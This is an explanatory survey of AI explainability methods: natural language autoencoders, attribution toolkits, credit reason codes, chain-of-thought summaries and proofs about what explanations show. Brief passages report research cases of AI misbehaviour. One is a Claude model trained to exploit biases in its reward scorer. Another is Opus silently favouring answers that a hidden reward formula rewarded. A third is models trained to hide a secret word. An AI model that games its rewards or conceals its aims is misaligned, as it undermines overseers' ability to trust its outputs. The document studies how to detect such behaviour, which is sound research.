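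An activation here means the whole list of numbers, h, that the target model computes at one layer for one token. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and computes ĥ, its estimate of h.
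3. The training procedure adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, the two models together minimise:

`loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²`

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because a gradient can't pass through its choice of words.

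The loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of various text snippets. They trained both copies on these guesses before the joint training began, and then penalized the verbalizer for straying far from the style of the guesses.

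They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

`FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)`

Suppose half of a model's activations are (1, 0), from passages about cats, and half are (0, 1), from passages about dogs. If the verbalizer writes the same sentence for all of them, the reconstructor can do no better than return the average, (0.5, 0.5), and the FVE is 0. If the verbalizer writes "cats" for the first half and "dogs" for the second, the reconstructor can return every activation exactly, and the FVE is 1. For the NLAs in the paper, learning from the guesses typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

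The method takes a lot of computation. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing the output by editing a description

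To test whether the descriptions had any connection to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added the difference Δ to the model's own activation:

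`h_new = h + α × |h| × Δ/|Δ|`

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have just promoted that word, whether or not the model had a plan. In a further experiment that avoided this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward.

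Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which adding the difference may simply work like adding a line to the prompt that tells the model even numbers bring a penalty. If so, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the output, but not that the original description was true of the model. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

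### False claims and the choice of layer

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target model was reading. For the couplet, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details.

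The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They measured only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where it is least needed, because there may be no independent way to check for a hidden aim or an unspoken belief.

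The content of a description also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network referred to this exploitation. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the exploitation itself.

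*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found something similar in versions of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, that were trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when it received an activation from an early layer. An NLA that read 28 layers at once recovered more of these secrets. A description may therefore omit something because the examiner read the wrong layer.

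### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The scheme's central weakness is that a description can contain false claims and still support good reconstruction. In the cats and dogs example, suppose the verbalizer writes "dogs" for every passage about cats and "cats" for every passage about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap, so the FVE is still 1 even though every description is false. Denamganaï proves more generally that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves the reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes it. Even a perfect score therefore does not guarantee that the descriptions are true.

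Zhang and Turner showed that actual training can come close to this. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for the model Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual guesses and one with guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, and the one trained with false guesses reached 0.68. But a judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as true of the text, compared with 0.7% for the other NLA. Joint training had lowered the normal NLA's figure from 21%.

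In the same study, joint training removed some bad content from the guesses. When every guess ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 rounds because it took up space without helping to identify the activation. Zhang and Turner suggest that the deliberately false descriptions survived because they still contained useful clues. These descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiments used one small, older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

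In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a published NLA for the same Qwen model. He replaced each claim with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. The true share may be higher, because the test is not very sensitive. But the reconstruction also stayed good when he paraphrased the explanations and got much worse when he masked their content words, which suggests that it depended on the general subject.

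Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. Suppose a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news, which an auditor would want most, could be false or missing with little effect on the score.

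### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

The descriptions can be useful even when they contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations evidently held information that the model could not produce when prompted directly.

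The descriptions are much less useful for separating a true account from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested this with conversations processed by Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A judge model had to distinguish a true summary of part of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% means no better than with an unrelated description and 100% means a perfect ranking, it scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions and about 25% with the Gemma ones. With the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%.

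Causes are even harder to identify from NLA descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to an NLA did not improve its predictions. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal relationship for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened with a different prompt. But in Denamganaï's experiments, the activations did contain information about causes that the NLA left out. A linear classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused an answer, while the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

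Researchers have tried several fixes. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the text vague. Training for longer did not solve the problem either, since some of their scores fell while the reconstruction kept improving. Dingeto instead trains the target model to keep certain facts easy to read from its activations, but this requires control over the model's training and covers only facts chosen in advance.

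In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions from that text alone. Their method beat the best competing method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details, and it invented patients' names far less often than methods trained directly on questions and answers. A reader can also inspect the reconstructed text before trusting an answer. But the method only recovers the text the model was given, which an examiner often already has, and does not show how the model used it.

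## Explanation systems built by companies

Technology companies offer toolkits that compute Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, so a lender does not have to program these methods itself. Some toolkits are free software that the lender runs on its own computers, and others are cloud services that explain a model the lender has uploaded.

Google and Amazon are winding down the two large cloud explanation services. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS now directs users to the open-source SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and Google suggests SHAP and LIME. SHAP's *Release notes* list version 0.51.0 in March 2026 and a later version.

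| Toolkit | Main methods | Access needed | Output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Explainability 360 | Rule learning, prototypes, contrastive explanations, LIME, SHAP | Queries and training data for many methods, white-box for some | Rules, examples, attributions | Version 0.3.0; upkeep since early 2025 unclear |
| Microsoft InterpretML | Explainable Boosting Machine; LIME and SHAP for other models | Training data for the first, queries for the others | A curve for each feature, attributions | Maintained; four releases in early 2026 |
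| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, XRAI, similar examples | Queries, gradients or activations, depending on the method | Attributions, image overlays, training examples | Closing on 16 March 2027 |
| Meta Captum | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, TCAV, influence functions, occlusion | Mostly white-box access to a model in the PyTorch framework | Scores for inputs, inner units, concepts and training examples | Maintained; version 0.9.0 |
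| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | KernelSHAP, partial dependence plots, bias metrics | Queries | Attributions for one case or the whole model | Existing customers only |
| Seldon Alibi Explain | Anchors, counterfactuals, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Queries or white-box, depending on the method | Rules, changed inputs, attributions | Unclear |

InterpretML's release dates come from piwheels' *interpret-core*. The last code change to IBM's toolkit recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* is from about February 2025. Endole's *Seldon Technologies Limited* listed Seldon as an active company in October 2025, but an active company may have stopped work on one of its products.

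According to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, version 0.3.0 of IBM's toolkit can compare two models trained for the same task and produce rules that describe where their predictions differ. Before replacing an old network, a lender could use this to find out which applicants the new one would treat differently.

InterpretML's best-known method, the Explainable Boosting Machine, replaces the network with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and, if needed, a term for some pairs of features. Jenkins (2026), in *Package {interpret}*, describes it as being as accurate as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In the lender's score, raising savings from 0 to 1 adds 2 points for an applicant with no income but only 1 point for an applicant whose income is 1. No sum of separate curves can reproduce this difference, so the model would need a term for income and savings together, which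 is harder to read than a curve.

Google's service can return similar training examples as well as attributions. In an example from Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a model mistakes the silhouette of a bird for a plane. The training pictures with the closest activations are all silhouettes of planes, which suggests that the developer should collect more silhouettes of birds. That is a reasonable guess, but their similar activations don't show that the model would have answered differently without the plane silhouettes.

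Captum can report how far Integrated Gradients attributions are from completeness, so a developer knows when to use more steps. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* equates a zero attribution with no contribution, but Applicant A's plain gradient is (0, 0), and she would lose the loan without her savings.

### One request to SageMaker Clarify

Suppose the lender already has its network on SageMaker and wants to explain applicant A's approval. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* and related pages describe the sequence:

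1. The lender's software sends A's record to an endpoint, the address at which the model accepts requests.
2. Clarify makes altered copies of the record, replacing some of the features with values from the baseline.
3. It sends the copies to the model and collects the scores.
4. It runs KernelSHAP's regression on the scores and returns A's own score along with an attribution for each feature.

The customer can choose the baseline. If the customer supplies none, Clarify computes one by clustering the input dataset. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* also suggests building an average record from the training data. These baselines can give different attributions. In the earlier case, half the past applicants were at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). With both records as the baseline, A's attributions are 0.25 for income and 0.75 for savings. The average record is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1.5.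 With that as the baseline, income and savings get 0.25 each. Averaging the records before the calculation, instead of the results after it, cuts the attribution to savings by two thirds.

AWS also describes using a person's own values in the baseline for demographic attributes and other features the person can't act on. This focuses the explanation on what the person could change, but the other features receive an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on them. An auditor looking for discrimination would therefore need to see the baseline along with the report.

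The second choice is the number of samples. If the customer doesn't set it, AWS's *Synthetic dataset* gives the default as:

`n = min(2 × features + 2,048, 2^features − 2)`

The second term is the number of ways to keep some of the features but not all of them. It is 2 for the lender's two features and 1,022 for 10 features. In both cases Clarify would score every combination, so there would be no sampling error. With 20 features the default is 2,088 combinations, about 0.2% of the possible ones. Clarify scores each combination once for every record in the baseline, so explaining one decision with a baseline of 50 records would require 104,400 predictions. Requests to the endpoint have a time limit. If a calculation takes too long, AWS advises customers to reduce the baseline or the number of samples, which can affect the explanation.

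The sampling is random, and according to AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig*, customers who want the same result each time must set the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A fixed seed makes a report reproducible, which an auditor needs, but the same sampling error recurs in every run.

The response contains the prediction and the attributions. AWS's *Code examples* include the result for the sentence "This is a good product", which a model scored at 0.977:

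| Word | Attribution |
|---|---|
| This | −0.007 |
| is | −0.018 |
| a | 0.020 |
| good | 0.125 |
| product | 0.033 |

The example allows up to 100 samples, and five words have only 30 such combinations, so these values should contain no sampling error. They add up to about 0.152. Since Shapley values add up to the difference between the sentence's score and the baseline, the model must have scored the sentence at about 0.824 with every word masked, a figure the response does not include. Someone who saw only the list might think "good" produced the high score, although the score was already high with every word masked.

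The customer can also request explanations only for predictions above a threshold. In AWS's example, the threshold is 0.8, and a record whose prediction is below it gets the prediction with an empty explanation.

### Settings that change the report

Other settings affect the attributions after the model has made its prediction. Clarify can express attributions as changes in probability or in log odds. A feature that raises a probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 on the first scale and 0.41 on the second. A feature that raises it from 98% to 99% adds only 0.01 on the first scale but 0.70 on the second. Which feature ranks higher therefore depends on the scale, and an applicant is unlikely to know which scale the lender used.

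Clarify describes a whole model by combining the attributions from many cases, using the mean of their absolute values, the median or the mean of their squares. Suppose that income has an attribution of 0 for four applicants and 2 for a fifth, while savings have 0.5 for all five. Savings rank above income by mean absolute value (0.5 to 0.4) and by median (0.5 to 0). Income ranks first by mean square (0.8 to 0.25), because squaring gives its one large value more weight.

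Sampling affects attributions in the other toolkits too. In Captum's worked example, Integrated Gradients gives the first input an attribution of −0.59. GradientShap, a related method that adds random noise, gives it −0.15 with nearly the same baseline and only four samples. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that increasing the number of steps or sampled paths to make the approximation more precise can change attributions "dramatically". A customer therefore can't tell whether the first attributions had converged without trying a higher setting.

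Plotting software can make an explanation unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, plotted SHAP and LIME results for text in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are read from right to left. The attributions were valid, but the plotting library drew the letters in the wrong order and, except in Hebrew, separated letters that should have joined. When they ran 200 words per language through text-recognition software, the character error rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, where 0 is perfect. A 2026 update to the library fixed the default plots for Arabic and Persian. But for users who had adopted a common workaround, the update reversed the text in all four languages without an error message. A moderator who relied on those plots would have seen a different explanation after the update, although the model and the attributions were the same.

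### Monitoring attributions for drift

A model may start to rely on different features when the people it scores change. SageMaker's Model Monitor, which also closed to new customers in July 2026, checks for this by comparing attributions from live data with earlier ones.

The customer first runs Clarify on reference data and stores the combined attributions. The example in AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* uses the average test record as the baseline, takes 100 samples and doesn't save the attributions for individual cases. The combined attributions are enough to monitor the model, but an auditor who later asked about one applicant would have to recalculate that applicant's explanation.

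AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the comparison with a hypothetical college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, class rank comes first, GPA second and the SAT last. The monitor calculates a score called NDCG:

`NDCG = [Σ a(f'_i) / log2(i + 1)] / [Σ a(f_i) / log2(i + 1)]`

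Here f_i is the feature ranked i-th in the training data, f'_i is the feature ranked i-th in the live data, and a is the attribution from the training data. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.32 + 0.35 = 0.72 and the denominator is 0.70 + 0.32 + 0.03 = 1.04, so the score is 0.69. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and the monitor raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

Some large changes would not trigger an alert at that threshold. If the SAT and GPA swapped places, the score would be 0.93. If GPA and class rank swapped, it would be 0.94, even though class rank had contributed only a tenth as much as GPA in training. The formula also ignores the size of the live attributions, so the SAT's could fall from 0.70 to 0.21 without affecting the score, as long as the order of the three features stayed the same.

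An alert contains little information about what changed. The sample in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* gives the score but no feature names, because the test covers all the features together. In its wording, a drift of 0.76 "exceeds" the threshold of 0.9, although a lower score means more drift. Someone still has to compare the two sets of attributions and find out whether the applicants or the data feed changed.

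### From a network's score to reason codes

Attribution reports suit developers, but American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. They usually do this with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too much existing debt". In 2018 Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, launched NeuroDecision Technology, a neural network scoring system designed to supply these codes.

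Equifax constrains the network so that each input can push the score only one way. More savings can raise an applicant's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. One way to guarantee this is to use activation functions that never decrease and to require that the weights along every path from an input to the output have a positive product. The weights in the lender's original network meet this requirement. The path from income has weights of −1 and −1, whose product is 1, and the path from savings has weights of −2 and −1, whose product is 2.

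The constraint makes the best value of each feature easy to find, since it is always at the same end of the range. Software can then compare an applicant's score with the highest attainable score and rank the features by how many points the applicant lost on each. The constraint also rules out absurd reasons for refusal, such as having too much in savings.

The reasons an applicant receives still depend on how the comparison works. Suppose income and savings each run from 0 to 1, and the best applicant has 1 on both and scores 2. Applicant B has an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.25, and scores 1. One method starts from the best applicant and changes one feature at a time to B's value. Changing income leaves the score at 2, while changing savings lowers it by 0.5, so savings would be the only reason given to B. Another method starts from B and raises one feature at a time to 1. Raising income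 adds 0.5 points and raising savings adds 1, so she would be given both reasons. Savings come first either way, but the first method leaves out income even though raising it to 1 would get her the loan.

The constraint reduces accuracy when the true relationship between a feature and the outcome changes direction. For example, in three equally large groups of borrowers, 80% might repay with no credit cards, 95% with two and 85% with eight. If more cards may never lower the score, the best a model can do with this feature alone is predict 80%, 90% and 90%, which underrates people with two cards and overrates those with eight. A feature's effect may also change direction depending on other features, and the constraint prevents the network from learning that too.

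Testing each path separately also excludes some harmless networks. The lender's alternative version, with two activations, fails because one path from income has weights of 1 and −1, even though more income never lowers the score. And a network can pass while relying on a spurious signal if that signal always moves the score in the same direction.

The last step, turning features into phrases, happens outside the network. Suppose an applicant loses 10 points on each of three measures of debt and 20 points for a short credit history. If each measure has its own phrase, the short history is the main reason. If all three share the phrase "too much existing debt" and the software adds their points, debt becomes the main reason, with 30 points. The lender can therefore change the main reason for a refusal by editing a table of phrases.

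### What users of language models see

Developers of large language models mostly explain their models' answers to users in words. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the chain of thought and displayed a summary written by a model. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the hidden chain.

Anthropic showed the full chain of thought for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then introduced summaries with Claude 4 in May. A smaller model condensed the longer chains, and developers paid for all the original tokens, including those they could not read. Google offered similar summaries for Gemini 2.5. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with public weights and a visible chain of thought.

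When a model's chain of thought is summarized, information can be lost at two stages. The chain may already omit an influence, such as the branch manager's remark about B's application. If the chain does mention it, the summarizer may leave it out as a minor detail, or make a hesitant argument sound confident. B, reading that the model "compared savings with existing debts", couldn't tell which of these had happened. An examiner with the full chain could check the summary against it, but couldn't tell from it whether the chain itself was complete.

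Developers have also released tools for looking inside models, mainly for models whose weights are public. When OpenAI described its work on GPT-4 in 2024, it published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released the same year, provides hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, and a successor covers Gemma 3. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library and its code for natural language autoencoders also work on open models. Researchers can use these tools to study how a Gemma model reaches an answer, but customers of Gemini or Claude do not receive the models' activations or autoencoders trained on them.

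### Monitoring a bank's language models from inside

Banks can apply such tools to open models that they run themselves. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, propose doing this with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. They argue that the opacity of language models is a serious problem in a regulated industry that uses them for tasks such as compliance, sentiment analysis and investment advice. Their experiments covered trading, sentiment, bias and the detection of false statements.

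By 2026 the analysts Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat were presenting mechanistic interpretability as a method for monitoring AI. *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026) lists sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and surrogate models among the subjects of Tatsat's talk that April. In October, the trade publication Risk.net released a podcast about the analysts' use of the method, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

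A simple monitor of this kind could run a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations as the model runs. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise company reports, and analysts have found a feature that tends to be active when the model makes up a figure. The monitor would record the feature's value for each summary and send any summary with a value above a threshold to a person. Unlike Clarify's drift monitor, it could flag a single answer without waiting for the model's average behaviour to change.

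The monitor's reliability would depend on the feature's label, which can be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers found with their addition feature. A bank can test the monitor on summaries with known errors and on accurate ones, and count how many of each it flags. It would have to repeat the test after each change of model, because an autoencoder trained on one model's activations may not fit the next model's.

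## What mathematical proofs say explanations can and cannot show

People who read an explanation of one decision usually draw conclusions about other decisions. If applicant B learns that her income contributed 0.5 points to her score, she may expect that a higher income would raise her score. Mathematicians have studied when such conclusions follow from an explanation, assuming that the software computed it exactly and that nobody is trying to mislead the reader.

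### Attributions and nearby inputs

With the baseline at (0, 0), income has a Shapley value of 0.5 for both applicant A, at (1, 1), and applicant B, at (0.5, 0.25). A small rise in income would raise B's score by the same amount but leave A's score at 2. Neither applicant can therefore tell from the attribution alone whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

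The proof treats the reader's task as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about how the model responds to a feature near the case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", and must choose between them from the attribution. Specificity is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and always choosing the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0, so guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the attribution guarantees more:

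`specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1`

It rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the reader.
2. The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere.

Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them the attributions do reveal how the model behaves.

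A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and the baseline is 0. One model's score is twice the income. A second model's score rises by 4 points per unit of income up to 0.75, then falls at the same rate. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 2 at the applicant's income, so any complete method attributes 2 points to income in both. Yet earning more would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second. Completeness ties the attribution to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the applicant's income, but a flexible model can behave in almost any way between those two points.

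The plain gradient doesn't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly shows whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes it can fail too, as A's gradient of zero showed.

### What an explanation rules out

In the 30 November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues test whether a reader can learn anything about a model's other predictions from an explanation. They start with all the models the reader considers possible and keep those that give the known output for the case. They then narrow these to the models that would also receive the same explanation, and draw a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it rules out a combination of outputs on the sample that was still possible given the known output alone.

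Suppose B knows that her score is 1 and its gradient is (1, 2). If she also knew that the model was linear, she could calculate everyone's score as x1 + 2·x2. If she knew only that it was differentiable, she could infer nothing certain about any other applicant from the gradient, because the function could start to curve immediately. A limit on the function's steepness would not help, because even a gentle slope can change direction abruptly.

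The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient could change by at most 1 per unit of distance, B could predict a score of 1.2 after raising her savings by 0.1, with an error of at most 0.005. The lender could not truthfully promise this limit for its own network, because the gradient jumps from (1, 2) to (0, 0) at the bend.

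Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited gradients and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with independent replacement | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
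| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with a known depth limit; functions of limited steepness, if the counterfactual's score is reported |
| Strong counterfactual | | All the classes in the row above |

SHAP fails on deep trees because its values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to any finite set of other inputs without changing the case's SHAP values. SHAP can even be uninformative about simple step functions if the features always match each other, as income and savings did among the lender's past applicants in an earlier example.

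A strong counterfactual is more useful than a weak one because it guarantees the decision for a whole region, in B's case everyone less than 0.22 away from her, rather than at only one point. But if the lender also reports that the weak counterfactual's point scores 1.7, against the 1.5 needed for approval, and that scores never change by more than 2.5 points per unit of distance, then everyone within 0.08 of that point would also be approved.

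### Useful advice can't always be stable

Suppose a second lender scores applicants by the higher of their income and savings and approves anyone who scores 1 or more. Applicants can move at most 0.6 from their present position, measured in a straight line. An applicant with income 0.9 and savings 0.1 has to raise her income, because she can't save enough, while one at (0.1, 0.9) has to raise her savings. An applicant halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), could do either. If the advice shifted gradually from income to savings along the line between the first two applicants, it would at some point tell someone to split her effort so that neither reached 1. Advice that works for everyone therefore has to switch abruptly from income to savings somewhere on that line.

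Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust for every model. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that would get the person a good enough outcome, whenever such a change is within reach. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input. Under mild conditions, however a good enough outcome is defined, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

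Even for a score as simple as x², SmoothGrad can fail to show that a change would help. Its attribution is 2x, so a person at 0 gets an attribution of 0, although moving in either direction would raise the score. Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure with a check that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel an attribution of 0, although darkening the background would have made the picture pass.

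The first lender's network has no such conflict. Its approved applicants form a convex region, one without dents or gaps, so every refused applicant has a single nearest point in it, and that point moves smoothly as her position changes. For models without this property, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before stability. They also suggest giving people several options at once. The applicant at (0.5, 0.5) would then get advice about both income and savings. If her savings fell, the savings advice might be dropped, but the income advice would stay.

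### How far the proofs reach

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers the worst case, and the models that developers train might be easier to interpret, so they also proved a result about averages. Suppose a model's score is ax² − x, with a drawn at random from the standard bell curve. The applicant has x = 1, and the baseline is split evenly between x = −0.8 and x = 0.8. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for 31% of the models. For this type of model and suitable baselines, the share of models with opposite signs is always between 25% and 50%.

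They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

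Günther and colleagues' definition is strict because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. The anchor "savings of at least 0.65" had a precision of 97% for A's approval. By this definition it is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, since any particular sample of applicants who meet the rule could all be exceptions. Yet an applicant drawn at random from those who meet it has a 97% chance of approval, which most people would find worth knowing. The paper leaves to future work any conclusions that hold only with high probability.

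Every tree used in practice also has a finite depth. A reader who knows the depth limit falls in the informative column of the table but may not have learned much, because a tree with a depth limit of 20 can have more than a million end points, each with its own output.

An informative explanation can still be misleading, even when there are limits on the model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate but whose SHAP scores are still misleading. In one of its simpler examples, a feature that is relevant to the prediction gets a score of 0.

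The proofs cover different kinds of data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to features such as pixels and incomes, but not directly to features with only two values, such as whether a word is present. Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data, so their results don't establish anything about language models.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same broad classes of model, provided that any anchors don't overlap. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds that explanations are also hard to check against decisions when there are many features, because each explanation covers such a small region that it rarely contains other cases that could be used to test it.

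Dropping the features with the smallest average absolute SHAP values across a dataset, as analysts often do, can remove a feature that the model depends on. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 for every input that can occur. This is possible because the SHAP calculation also uses the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur, and these can cancel the feature's effect.

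To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that those combinations are included. They prove that a feature with a small average is then safe to drop, even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly. This is one of the few positive guarantees for a method in common use, but it applies to the model as a whole and would not explain B's refusal.

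### Querying the model and reporting stability

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, an examiner can change it at random many times and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the examiner wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature could move the output by 1%. For one feature, five random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, would require about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so 20 features would require about 200 million.

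Estimating how often the output changes takes far fewer queries than ruling out any change. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) estimate this frequency in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* for explanations that select the most important parts of an input. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more parts changed the answer to "coral reef".

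Jin and colleagues define the stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r parts are added at random. To estimate it within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing that margin, an examiner needs:

`N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

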